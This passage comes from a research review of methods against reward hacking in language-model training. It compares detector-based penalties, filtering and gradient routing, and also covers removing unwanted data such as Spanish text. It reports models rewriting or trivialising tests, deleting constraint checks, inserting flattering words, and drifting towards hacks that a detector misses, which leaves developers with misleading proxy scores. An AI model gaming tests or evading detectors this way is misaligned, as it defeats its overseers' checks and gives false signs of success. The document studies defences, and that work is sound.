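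Accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with hacking. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hack rate of 40% to 60%, so with three runs per setting, a single bad run could dominate the average. The hack rate exceeded 20% in four of the 15 filtering runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. This suggests that penalties deter hacking better, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

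### Why an 80% detector beat a 90% one

The probe was about 80% accurate during training with a penalty, yet none of its three penalty runs ended in hacking, and none produced more than three hacks in all of training. With the 90%-accurate random labels, one of the three penalty runs ended in hacking, and the average hack rate was 15%.

Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that the probe may respond to early signs of hacking as well as to hacks themselves. They did not test this, and the comparison depends on one bad run, but their explanation is plausible because accuracy counts all errors equally. If a detector flags a correct solution that also rewrites the tests, the benchmark counts that as a false alarm. The flag may still help by discouraging the model from rewriting tests before it does so to cheat.

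The judge is a more extreme case. It was right only about half the time during training but caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. If 5% of attempts were hacks and the judge caught 90% of them, 50% accuracy would mean it also flagged about 52% of the honest attempts. It gave some protection against hacking when used as a penalty but failed in two of three runs when used as a filter. Both uses significantly reduced how much the model learned about coding.

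According to the penalty formula, the less accurate detectors should have given worse results. With the 70%-accurate labels, a penalty of 3 should deter hacking only on problems that the model solves more than 60% of the time. Yet the only penalty run whose hack rate exceeded 20% used the 90%-accurate labels. The formula predicts whether hacking increases expected reward, but it doesn't account for how long the model takes to discover hacks. Hacks were extremely rare at the start, and 200 steps may have been too few for a weak incentive to have its full effect.

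### How filtering and penalties failed

In one run that used the probe as a filter, the share of dropped attempts rose above 50%. Correct solutions were rare and most of the other remaining attempts were failures, so the few missed hacks had a large influence on each update, and hacking took over within a few steps.

Suppose a group of 16 contains ten hacks that the detector catches, one that it misses and five failures, with rewards of 3.5 for every hack and 0.5 for every failure. Without filtering, each hack has an advantage of +0.67. After filtering, the missed hack is compared only with the five failures, and its advantage rises to +2.24. Filtering still reduces the total push towards hacking, because ten of the eleven hacks no longer contribute, but all of the remaining push is towards the kind of hack the detector misses. GRAFT would not avoid this entirely, since its formula would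 give the missed hack an advantage of +1.80 in the retain adapter.

The 0.8 in the formula example comes from the failed penalty run. After about 50 steps, the 90%-accurate labels missed a few hacks. Because there were so few hacks, these misses raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all attempts. By about step 100, hacks made up around 20% of attempts, or about 50 in each batch of 256, and their average reward then settled close to the expected 0.8. The detector was still working as designed, but hacking still received more reward than failing.

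Wong, Engels and Nanda saw each of these failures in only one or two runs. They also noticed that detectors tended to become less accurate during runs that ended in hacking, but they had too few runs to tell whether the hacking caused this.

### Ten runs per setting

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper on the same project, added a medical-advice environment in which the model earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

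The results look less favourable in the later paper by Wong and colleagues, which used ten runs per setting and doubled training in the coding environment to 400 steps. They applied penalties using a probe and a judge, Qwen3-235B, that they had not tailored to the hack. Most runs ended in hacking. The judge's penalty left coding performance only slightly above its starting level, and the probe's left it slightly below.

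Random labels with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as these detectors or better, even where the detectors had been at least as accurate before training. This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which the probe beat the random labels. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 probe had learned from examples of the hack itself, whereas the main 2026 probe had learned from unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy. When Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three of their own runs, its penalty also suppressed hacking in new runs.

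The penalty formula gives a rough idea of how large a penalty the general-purpose detectors required. The table uses their error rates on labelled answers before training, and its last column shows the minimum penalty for a problem that the model cannot solve, where R − b is 3.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 24.6 |
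| Probe, main threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 7.2 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 4.7 |

All of these minimum penalties are above 3, the standard penalty in the paper. Loosening the probe's threshold raises recall from 51% to 88%, but the extra false alarms cancel most of the benefit. The required penalty is smaller if the model can sometimes solve the problem, and at a solve rate of 20%, the minimum for the main probe is 5.8.

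Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer. Light penalties did not reduce hacking, but heavier ones did. However, when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so that almost every answer was penalised, 40% of runs collapsed into giving useless answers. The average penalty was then close to the reward for a correct solution, so the model gained little by solving the problem.

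Better detectors and settings did help. In the medical environment, Wong and colleagues combined easier questions and a lower threshold with either a stronger judge or filtering by the probe. Both combinations reduced the hack rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not measurably fall with the judge. In a third environment, where the model wrote short biographies and could get more reward by inventing details, the improved judge cut the hack rate by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. So a penalty can be enough, at least when the judge is strong and the developer can choose the problems.

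Filtering, by contrast, could fail even with true labels. In the coding environment, four of the ten runs that used them for filtering ended in hacking, although the filter removed every hack. This happened because an attempt counted as a hack only if the model both rewrote the tests and got the problem wrong. If it rewrote the tests but solved the problem, the attempt stayed in training and earned full reward. Rewriting the tests therefore became more common, and the model could also do it on problems it could not solve.

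Routing with the same labels would have the same gap. A correct solution that also rewrote the tests would not count as a hack under this definition, so it would go unflagged and update the retain parameters. The deployed model could then learn to rewrite tests. Flagging every attempt that rewrote the tests would close the gap, but would also stop some correct solutions from updating the retain parameters.

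Ward and colleagues recommend weighing the better learning that a penalty often allows against the risk that it will teach the model to hack undetected. They also suggest that a developer with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

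## How much can the detector miss at random before suppression fails?

Cloud and colleagues were the first to test routing with scarce labels. The agent they trained in the five-by-five grid was a very small network, with about 273,000 parameters. Later experiments follow the same plan on language models, reducing the share of unwanted examples that are labelled and then comparing routing with simpler uses of the same labels.

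### Labels on as few as 1% of squares

Each episode began with the agent and the two target squares in random positions. Each target had the same fixed probability of being under oversight, independently of the other. The episode ended when the agent reached a target or had made 32 moves. The researchers scored the trained agents +1 for reaching the wanted square, −1 for the unwanted one and 0 for neither, with a small discount for each move. They lowered the probability of oversight as far as 1%.

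Labels were therefore missing at random, but the agent could see which squares were labelled, so it could learn to behave differently on the unlabelled ones.

Cloud and colleagues compared routing with three other ways to use the labels:

- Naive training gave −1 for reaching the unwanted square under oversight and +1 for reaching a target in any other case.
- Filtering used only the episodes whose outcome the training process knew. It kept the labelled episodes and dropped the unlabelled ones, whereas a filter for reward hacking drops the flagged attempts and keeps the rest.
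- Oracle filtering could see every outcome but trained on a random share of the episodes, equal to the oversight probability. No developer could do this in practice. It shows how much an agent can learn when the labelled episodes are a fair sample.

The naively trained agent learned to walk to the unwanted square whenever that square was the closer target and was not under oversight. Filtering failed because whether an episode had a label depended on where the agent went, so the labelled episodes were not a fair sample. Below 40% oversight, the filtered agent never learned to take the shortest path to the wanted square, however long it trained, although the agent trained with oracle filtering eventually did.

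Routing gave useful results at 1% oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as naive training and filtering did at 30%. At 10%, oracle filtering needed three to four times as many training steps to reach routing's score, but finished about 0.2 points higher. The routed agent almost never headed for the unwanted square, but it walked onto that square when the square lay on the shortest path to the wanted one.

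Labels were also more plentiful than an oversight rate of 1% suggests. Each agent trained for 20,000 steps, with 512 copies of the environment running in parallel. That is more than ten million rollouts, so even at 1% the training process probably had labels for around 100,000 of them. The experiment is evidence that routing can work when labels cover a small share of the data, but not that it can work with a small number of labels.

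### Spanish stories without labels

Cloud and colleagues also varied the labelling rate in their test on children's stories, where the unwanted stories were those about trees and forests, which made up 20% of the data. They trained at least five models per setting. Whenever some of the unwanted stories lacked a label, routing raised the loss on unwanted stories by more than filtering did. This was still true after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 of them.

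The loss on the other stories also rose, and rose further as the researchers routed more data. A model that has become worse at everything will also be worse at stories about trees, so a high loss on those stories does not prove that routing removed the unwanted material selectively.

Shilov and colleagues dealt with this problem in their bilingual experiment by tracking both losses throughout training. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. Spanish, the unwanted language, made up about 61% of the data. They knew the language of every story, so they could simulate a detector with random misses by moving a chosen share of the Spanish stories into SGTM's uncertain class, where stories update both sets of parameters.

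They compared SGTM with the 2024 version of routing and with a filter that dropped the flagged Spanish text. The developer wanted the model to learn English but not Spanish, so a good result is a low loss on English and a high loss on Spanish.

| Method | Loss on English | Loss on Spanish as the detector misses more |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Lowest | Falls quickly after the first few misses |
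| SGTM | Higher than filtering | Falls slowly |
| 2024 version | Highest | Falls slowly, but always lower than with SGTM |

With a perfect detector, there is little reason to use anything but filtering, because the filtered model never sees any Spanish. But at every nonzero miss rate tested, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did.

Leaving just 1% of the Spanish unflagged, about 7 million tokens, was enough for the small filtered model to learn a good deal of simple Spanish. SGTM, trained with the same detection mistakes, ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a model whose training data contained no Spanish. However, SGTM's English was worse, with a final loss about equal to the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

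At any given level of English during training, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model. A general loss of ability therefore cannot explain the gap, although that cost again raises the objection that a less capable model might simply be worse at both languages.

In a wider set of runs, Shilov and colleagues varied both recall and the false-alarm rate. SGTM's advantage over filtering in removing Spanish was especially large when recall was between 40% and 80%. This advantage must shrink as recall approaches zero, because a detector that flags nothing gives SGTM nothing to route.

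### Measuring what leaks through

Losses are hard to interpret by themselves, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into an amount of training data. They call the result leakage and measure it in four steps:

1. Train several ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and record each model's loss on Spanish.
2. Train a model with SGTM while leaving some of the Spanish unflagged, then ablate the forget parameters and measure its loss on Spanish.
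3. Find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, by interpolating between the two nearest models from the first step.
4. Divide that number by the number of unflagged Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

As a formula:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unflagged Spanish tokens in the routed run)

When the detector missed 20% of the Spanish, the SGTM model trained on about 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens. After ablation, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

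Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed examples exactly as an ordinary model would. If the detector misses a share q of the unwanted data and routing has leakage λ, a filter would have to miss only a share λq to leave the model with the same Spanish loss as routing. With q at 20% and λ at 0.67%, that share is 0.13%. On this measure, routing with 80% recall removed as much Spanish as filtering with about 99.9% recall.

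For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as the detector missed no more than 40% of the Spanish. In the worst combination, with 40% missed and a leakage of 0.02, the equivalent filter would miss 0.8% of the Spanish.

A leakage of 0.7% means that the model learned as much Spanish as it would from 0.7% of the missed text. The first few million tokens of a language teach a model more per token than later ones do, since they cover the common words and basic grammar, so the model could have learned well over 0.7% of the Spanish that all of the missed text would have taught it.

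The loss may also exaggerate how much Spanish the model lacks. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises its loss even if it retains some Spanish. In their main comparison, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training one small adjustment per token in the vocabulary after ablation. They left the correction out when measuring leakage, to simplify comparisons between models of different sizes. Measured leakage might have been higher with it.

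Languages are also unusually easy to separate. Almost any sentence identifies a story as Spanish, so unflagged Spanish closely resembles the flagged Spanish that trained the forget parameters. The researchers' gradient measurements are consistent with this, since unflagged Spanish mainly changed the forget parameters. Dishonest programs can resemble honest ones much more closely than Spanish stories resemble English ones, so leakage could be higher for them.

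### Leakage and model size

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with about 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. The larger models had lower leakage at every miss rate. Each model's forget parameters were one attention head and 64 neurons per block, so they made up a smaller share of the larger models.

This trend is encouraging because developers would want to use the method on much larger models. Shilov and colleagues contrast it with data poisoning research, which found that the number of malicious examples needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same holds for examples that a filter misses by accident, filters must become more accurate as models and datasets grow.

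But the trend covers only an eightfold range of sizes, and the larger models also trained on proportionally more data. The largest trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so its forget parameters had more flagged Spanish to learn from, which might account for part of the improvement.

A falling leakage percentage also does not guarantee that less gets through in total. If a dataset grows eightfold and the detector keeps missing the same share, the amount of unflagged text grows eightfold too. Leakage would then have to fall to an eighth of its earlier value to keep the equivalent number of leaked tokens constant.

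Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They used GRAM, which gives each specialised subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, a removable module made of extra neurons in every block. Training on text about a subject updates that subject's module, and also updates the general parameters at a rate the developer sets.

The GRAM experiments compared seven models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with models trained on filtered data. The removal score is the fraction of its training run that a baseline model of the same size, trained on all the data, needed to reach the same loss. For example, a model with its virology module deleted scores 0.3 if its virology loss matches the baseline's loss 30% of the way through training. GRAM scored about the same as filtering at every size, and for both methods the score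 on removed subjects fell as models grew. The larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones in absolute terms, but they were further behind baselines of their own size.

Every batch in these runs had an accurate label. The runs therefore show that routing can match filtering in larger models when the detector makes no mistakes, but filtering is already adequate in that case. They don't show whether the leakage result holds at 5 billion parameters.

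Roland and colleagues tested incomplete labels in a separate experiment, where they removed the labels from half of all the data. With filtering, they treated the unlabelled half as general text and trained on it as usual. They did the same with a method that first trains a model on filtered data and then adds each subject with a LoRA adapter. With GRAM, they trained on the unlabelled half with all modules switched on, so that the relevant module could learn from it without a subject label.

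After deletion, the GRAM model scored much lower on the removed subjects than either alternative. This agrees with the bilingual experiment and extends its result from a whole language to specialised subjects. The researchers did not repeat the test at different sizes, so the evidence that leakage falls with scale still covers only models of up to 64 million parameters.

### Recall down to 10% in reinforcement learning

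All of these language-model experiments used fixed training text. In reinforcement learning, missed hacks can multiply as training goes on, so even a small early leak could grow.

Ward and colleagues tested this with SmolLM2-135M in their six toy environments. The tasks were repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list and answering three kinds of short question. On half of the prompts in each environment, the model could earn extra reward by hacking. The researchers flagged each instance of the kinds of hack that the detector could recognise with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. They ran each setting three times.

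The detector kept its blind spots throughout the sweep, so its recall over all hacks could be lower than these figures. The sweep measures the effect of adding random misses to the systematic ones.

To see how demanding the lowest setting is, suppose the model with both adapters on has learned to hack whenever it can, always in a recognisable way. Then 256 of each batch's 512 attempts in the target environment would be hacks.

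| Recall | Flagged hacks | Missed hacks | Share of hacks among attempts that update the retain adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 256 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 128 | 128 | 33% |
| 25% | 64 | 192 | 43% |
| 10% | 26 | 230 | 47% |

Without any detector, the share would be 50%. If routing only kept flagged hacks away from the retain adapter, a detector with 10% recall would be almost useless.

GRAFT ended with less hacking than a reward penalty at every level of recall. Even at 10% recall, it cut hacking substantially in many of the six environments. But GRAFT often did worse than the penalty at the task itself, so a developer who cares mainly about performance might prefer the penalty in some of these environments, even though it leaves more hacking.

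The comparison is also somewhat unfair to penalties, because Ward and colleagues fixed the penalty at 2 for the whole sweep instead of choosing it for each environment, and lower recall requires a larger one. In one of the question-answering environments, the model can gain up to 0.9 by adding flattering phrases to its answer. At 10% recall, a penalty of 2 takes away only 0.2 on average, so flattery can still increase the model's average reward. The penalty would have to exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, to prevent this. The penalty of 10 that they used for that environment in the main experiment would have been just enough to deter the recognisable hacks, but not the ones in the blind spot.

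GRAFT had its own disadvantage in the toy environments, where its anchor attempts came from the hackable tasks themselves. The weakened detector probably also supplied the flags for penalising those attempts. If so, at 10% recall it missed most of the hacks among them, and those hacks kept their reward, which would encourage hacking in the retain adapter. The damage would depend on how often the model hacks with the forget adapter off. Before training, hack rates in these environments ranged from 0.3% to about 15%, so most of them initially had little hacking for the anchor updates to reinforce.

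In some of Ward and colleagues' runs with these small models, the deployed configuration stopped hacking only after the total reward had levelled off. A developer who ended training as soon as the reward stopped rising could therefore be left with a model that still hacks, and might wrongly blame this on the detector's recall.

### A larger model with 20% of the hacks labelled

The largest test of random misses is Ward and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3-32B, in which a random 20% of the hacking records were labelled. Removing the labelled records would only lower the share of hacks in the data from half to about 44%.

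The records came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of 331 command-line tasks whose grading a model can cheat. The researchers trained on 232 of the tasks and tested on the other 99, giving the model up to 64 turns on each. A separate language model judged whether each attempt was a hack. An attempt counted as correct only if it passed the grading and the judge did not label it a hack.

They tested each model under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained only the task. In the other, it also told the model to act as an authorised tester and look for ways to pass without doing the intended work. The second condition reveals a tendency to hack that might stay hidden in ordinary use.

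When instructed to hack, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 tasks. The untrained model and a model fine-tuned on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30%. When the researchers trained both adapters on all the data without routing and then deleted one, the model hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model produced about as many correct solutions as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly.

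The gap between 0% and 80% is strong evidence that the flags mattered, because the two models had the same adapters and the same data. The exact figure of 0% is less certain, because each model made only one attempt per task, and zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Each method also had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

Surprisingly, GRAFT did better than perfect filtering. The original parameters of Qwen3-32B stayed fixed, and with those parameters alone the model hacked on about 30% of the tasks when asked. Deleting the forget adapter cannot push the rate below that level. The retain adapter must therefore have learned something that counteracts hacking and that the perfectly filtered model did not learn from honest examples alone. The experiment does not identify what that was.

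A rate of zero is also not clearly the best outcome under this prompt. The prompt asked the model to test the grading system, so a model that solves the task honestly instead has not done what the user wanted. Ward and colleagues make this point and treat the result only as evidence that routing can weaken a tendency.

Without the instruction, the results do not separate the methods well. The model trained with no safeguard and the one trained with filtering on the 20% labels both hacked on more than about 5% of tasks. Every other method stayed below roughly that rate, including GRAFT without routing, which also found more correct solutions than GRAFT did. With 99 tasks, 5% is about five tasks, and the error bars are too wide to rank the methods below that rate. This condition is closer to ordinary use, and the experiment shows that filtering with 20% recall was not enough in it, but does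 not show that a developer needed routing to do better.

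## What if the detector always misses one kind of misbehaviour?

The labels in the Qwen3-32B experiment were missing at random. If a detector instead always misses one kind of hack, a model can learn the feature that separates the caught hacks from the missed ones, and penalizing the caught hacks encourages it to learn that feature.

### Why training drifts towards undetectable hacks

Call a hack detectable if it is of a kind that the detector flags, and undetectable if it falls in the blind spot. In a simplified picture of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the probability of a behaviour by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let p_u and p_d be the probabilities of an undetectable and a detectable hack, r_u and r_d their average rewards, and η the step size. After t updates:

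p_u / p_d = (starting ratio) · exp[ η · t · (r_u − r_d) ]

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here:

- With a blind spot and a penalty of P, the difference is P.
- With random misses and a penalty, both kinds of hack earn the same average reward, so the difference is zero.
- With routing, both kinds keep their full reward, so the difference is zero even if the detector has a blind spot.

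If η · P is 0.05, the ratio doubles about every 14 updates and grows by a factor of roughly 22,000 over 200 updates. The model doesn't need any information about the detector for this to happen. It only has to produce a few undetectable hacks early on, which then get more reward than the detectable ones.

In real networks, similar behaviours share parameters, so penalising one kind of hack may make the other kind rarer too, at least for a while. We would need experiments to find out how far this effect goes.

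The drift also occurs with detectors that nobody designed to fail. When Wong and colleagues used a probe to penalise hacks, the first hacks to spread were those the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. In their biography environment, a probe that caught 68% of the hacks in a labelled dataset caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

### A detector for one hack out of three

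Ward and colleagues' main reinforcement-learning experiment used Countdown-Code, where the model returns both a solution file and a test file. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13. An honest answer is 2 × 3 + 7. The model can also get full reward in three dishonest ways:

- **Trivial test:** it replaces the test with a function that always passes, and the expression no longer matters.
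- **Constraint removal:** it deletes the check that each number appears exactly once, and submits 3 + 3 + 7.
- **Problem substitution:** it changes the target to 12 and submits 2 + 3 + 7.

The detector flags every trivial test and nothing else. This blind spot could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model. Khalifa and colleagues examined which hacks two Qwen2.5 models had learned in this environment. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had first trained on examples that included a few hacks, hacked on 96% of problems, almost always by overriding the test. The 3-billion-parameter model, which had seen no such examples, hacked on 61% of problems, always by changing the target. A detector that checked only the test file would have had a recall of about 100% on the larger model and zero on the smaller one.

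Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same data so that it would consistently discover hacking during reinforcement learning. This starting model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. Trivial tests accounted for 2.0 percentage points, constraint removal for 1.6, problem substitution for 0.8 and other hacks for the rest. The detector's recall at the start was therefore about 43%, and a batch of 1,024 attempts would have contained around 16 constraint removals that a penalty could favour.

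They trained for 200 steps and measured the hack rate on prompts where hacking is possible. They measured task performance as the share of problems solved in a version without the two files, where the model has nothing to tamper with.

### Results on Countdown-Code

With no safeguard, the model came to use trivial tests on most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and average task performance fell far below the starting model's.

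The penalty eliminated trivial tests, but the model learned to remove the constraint instead. It did so on about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before the penalty was applied, so it became much more dishonest than the starting model. The detector's recall fell from 43% to zero. Results were similar for every penalty size the researchers tried.

GRAFT's deployed model hacked on 1.6% of attempts, less than the starting model, and its task performance rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. These are averages over eight runs, with standard errors of 0.4 points for hacking and 1.0 for performance. (The paper's main text reports a gain of roughly 16 points, but the figures in its appendix give 19.) Before ablation, the same models used trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts.

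The researchers compared GRAFT with several other methods, using three runs for each:

- Inoculation prompting tells the model to hack during training and drops that instruction afterwards, on the theory that the model then ties the hacking to the instruction. It reduced hacking without eliminating it, and task performance was lower than with GRAFT.
- Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during training that pushes it towards hacking, and removes the vector afterwards. It had the same two shortcomings.
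- Training only on the anchor environment of LeetCode problems taught no hacking but improved arithmetic only slightly.
- GRAFT without routing, which still deletes the forget adapter at the end, matched GRAFT's task performance but hacked on about 22% of attempts.

The last of these is the most informative control. It used the same adapters, anchor environment and learning rate as GRAFT, so the drop from 22% to 1.6% must come from what GRAFT did with the detector's flags. The comparison with the penalty is less well controlled, because the penalty used a learning rate three times as high as GRAFT's. Ward and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method, using only measurements that a developer would have. With a lower learning rate, the penalty run might have learned constraint removal more slowly. The anchor updates made little difference. Three runs without them averaged 0.4% hacking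 and 77.8% task performance.

GRAFT avoided creating undetectable hacks in this experiment, but the experiment didn't test whether ablation can remove one that the model has learned thoroughly. Constraint removal and problem substitution never became common during GRAFT's training, even with both adapters on. The full model had settled on trivial tests, which need no arithmetic, and nothing discouraged it from using them.

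The detector was also much weaker than it needed to be. Every hack in Countdown-Code involves editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files before and after would catch them all. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty based on complete detection of this kind, hacking fell below 20% and the model kept improving at the real task. Penalties of a quarter to three-quarters of the full reward all worked, and the larger ones worked better. The penalty therefore failed in Ward and colleagues' experiment because of the detector's blind spot, not because of the task. A developer could just use the better detector in this environment, but routing is meant for cases where no such detector exists.

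### Choosing a model with the same blind spot

A developer normally trains several models and deploys the one with the best measurements. Those measurements come from the same detector, so they miss the same kind of misbehaviour.

Ward and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simple selection rule. Their hypothetical developer scores each model by its proxy reward minus twice its rate of flagged hacks. Each attempt then contributes to the score as follows:

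| Attempt | Proxy reward | Deduction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Detectable hack | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Undetectable hack | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An undetectable hack scores the same as an honest success. A model that solves 70% of problems honestly and never hacks would score 0.70. A model that solves 60% honestly and hacks undetectably on another 28% would score 0.88, so the developer would deploy the second model.

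Among the methods other than GRAFT, this rule picks the penalised model, which has a high proxy reward and no flagged hacks. The model hacks on 28% of attempts, but the evidence available to the developer suggests that the penalty has solved the problem.

The illustration doesn't include GRAFT's models, and they wouldn't necessarily score highest. Hacks inflate the proxy reward, so a model with almost none could score lower than the penalised one. A developer who relied on proxy reward might try routing, see a lower score and go back to the penalty.

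Reading some attempts by hand would take little effort and would be a useful defence in a case like this. If 28% of attempts are hacks, ten chosen at random will include at least one hack about 96% of the time. But the reader has to recognise the hack, which is easy when the model has deleted a line from a short test file and much harder in a long program.

### When only half the prompts allow hacking

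In the main experiment every prompt could be hacked, so a model that always hacked got no more practice at solving the task honestly. Ward and colleagues also ran a version in which tampering with the test earned nothing on half the prompts. In those prompts, they told the model that only its expression counted and that changes to the test would be ignored.

All the methods did better in this version. They all reached about the same task performance, because even a model that hacked whenever it could still had to learn the arithmetic for the other half of the prompts. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. GRAFT still hacked less than the remaining methods.

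This weakens the case for GRAFT. Its advantage in task performance seems to depend on the other methods giving the model little honest practice, and a realistic mixture of training tasks would probably include many with no loophole. Inoculation prompting is also far simpler, because it needs no extra parameters and the researchers used the detector only beforehand, to help choose the prompt.

The success of inoculation prompting can depend on the wording of the prompt, which is a weakness. Ward and colleagues tried several wordings, most of which told or allowed the model to rewrite the test, and reported results for the strongest. That wording did worse than GRAFT when every prompt was hackable. It is unclear which of these versions is closer to real training.

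### Six toy tasks with built-in blind spots

The blind spot varies more widely across the six toy environments for SmolLM2-135M. In each, the model can learn to tell from a feature of the prompt whether a hack will earn extra reward. City questions, for example, are hackable only if the city is in the Americas, and sums only if the answer is over 1,000. The last column of the table gives the detector's approximate recall before training, calculated from the hack rates Ward and colleagues measured in the untrained model.

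| Task | Hack | What the detector misses | Recall before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it more than once | Repeats with other words in between | 33% |
| Add two numbers | Insert "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" | 81% |
| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with something between the numbers, such as commas | 30% |
| Answer questions about objects | Insert the same four words | Answers with only "indeed" | 20% |
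| Answer questions about cities | Insert the same four words | Answers without "indeed" | 59% |
| Answer questions posed by different people | Insert flattering words | Answers without "beautiful" | 33% |

Outside their blind spots, these detectors catch every hack.

The researchers trained each method three times per task. The methods differed clearly in the kinds of hack that remained:

| Method | Detectable hacks | Undetectable hacks |
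|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Common | Common |
| Penalty | Almost none | Common |
| Filtering | Almost none | Common |
| GRAFT without routing | Common | Common |
| GRAFT before ablation | Common | Common |
| GRAFT after ablation | Almost none | Almost none |

Models trained with the penalty or with filtering still hacked, but nearly always in a form that the detector missed, as the simplified picture predicts. The researchers chose the penalty separately for each task, so a badly chosen penalty is unlikely to explain this.

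With both adapters on, GRAFT's models hacked in both ways and never learned which kind of hack the detector flagged. Deleting the forget adapter then removed both kinds. In some of the tasks, undetectable hacks appeared throughout training, unlike in Countdown-Code. These tasks are therefore better evidence than Countdown-Code that deleting the forget adapter can remove hacks the detector never flagged, although the model is tiny and the hacks mostly just add a word or two.

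These GRAFT runs also penalised flagged anchor attempts. Ward and colleagues ran another version with no penalty, using the unhackable prompts as anchors. GRAFT's deployed models still did not hack, even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt. A penalty baseline with the same kind of anchors failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six tasks, even when anchors made up half the data. However, the gains in task performance in this version can't be clearly attributed to GRAFT, because training on the unhackable prompts often improves performance even without routing.

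### When the common hack is the undetectable one

Ward and colleagues also tested swapping the detectable and undetectable hacks. GRAFT still reduced hacking to around zero on the city questions and on the questions posed by different people, but on the addition task the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time.

They attribute the two successes to the substantial share of hacks that stayed detectable after the swap. In the addition task, most of the untrained model's hacks used "indeed". It inserted one of the four words in 14.7% of cases, but only 2.8% were hacks without "indeed". Once the detector stopped catching "indeed" and started catching the other words, it may have had little to flag.

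However, low recall at the start cannot be the full explanation, because GRAFT worked on the object questions, where the detector also misses answers with only "indeed" and begins with a recall of about 20%. Which hack becomes dominant during training probably matters more. Without a safeguard, models trained on the object questions came to use both "indeed" and "actually" often, so the detector would have had more and more to flag. In the addition task, the researchers had arranged for training to favour the hack that was originally detectable. After the swap, training would favour the hack that the detector misses, so the forget adapter would receive few flagged examples while unflagged hacks kept updating both adapters.

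If this is right, GRAFT can cope with a blind spot for a rare hack much better than with one for the dominant hack. The missed hack could plausibly be a rare one, because developers tend to write detectors for hacks they have already seen, and those are likely to be the common ones. But the detector could still miss the dominant hack on a new task or a new model, since even the two Qwen2.5 models had completely different hacks. The developer would get no warning, because the deployed model's hacks would be in the blind spot and the measured hack rate would be near zero whether the true rate was 0% or 60%.

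### When no honest attempts are left

Routing also failed on a harsher version of the sorting task, for a reason that has little to do with the detector. In sorting, unlike in most of the toy tasks, the hack replaces the right answer. A model can add "indeed" to a correct answer about a banana, but it can't both sort a list and copy it unsorted.

The rewards give the model a strong incentive to copy. For example, the list 9, 2, 5, 1, 8 should become 1, 2, 5, 8, 9. A perfect sort earns 1.0 for the task and nothing for copying. A verbatim copy has two of the five numbers in the right place, which earns 0.4 for the task. The copying reward is the share of positions that match the input, minus the share that would match after a perfect sort, which here is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the two rewards are added together, copying earns as much as perfect sorting, and it is far easier for a 135-million-parameter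 model.

In the standard version, the unhackable prompts end with an instruction to reply with only the sorted list, so the model can learn to sort when it sees this instruction and copy otherwise. The harsher version drops the instruction, and the only sign that a prompt is unhackable is that its largest number comes first. The model did not learn to use this sign. It tried to copy on every prompt, including those where copying earned little, and never learned to sort.

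GRAFT could not help, because the full model had the same incentive to copy as a model with no safeguard. The retain adapter learns the task from honest attempts that the full model happens to make. If all 32 answers to a prompt are copies, none of them is a sorted list that the update could reinforce, whichever parameters it changes.

A penalty did slightly better at sorting, because it reduced the reward for copying and so gave the model more reason to try the real task. Ward and colleagues point out that with a stronger detector, a large enough change to the reward would solve the problem entirely. In Countdown-Code, the penalty's effect on the model's behaviour caused the trouble, whereas here the model would have learned nothing useful without such an effect.

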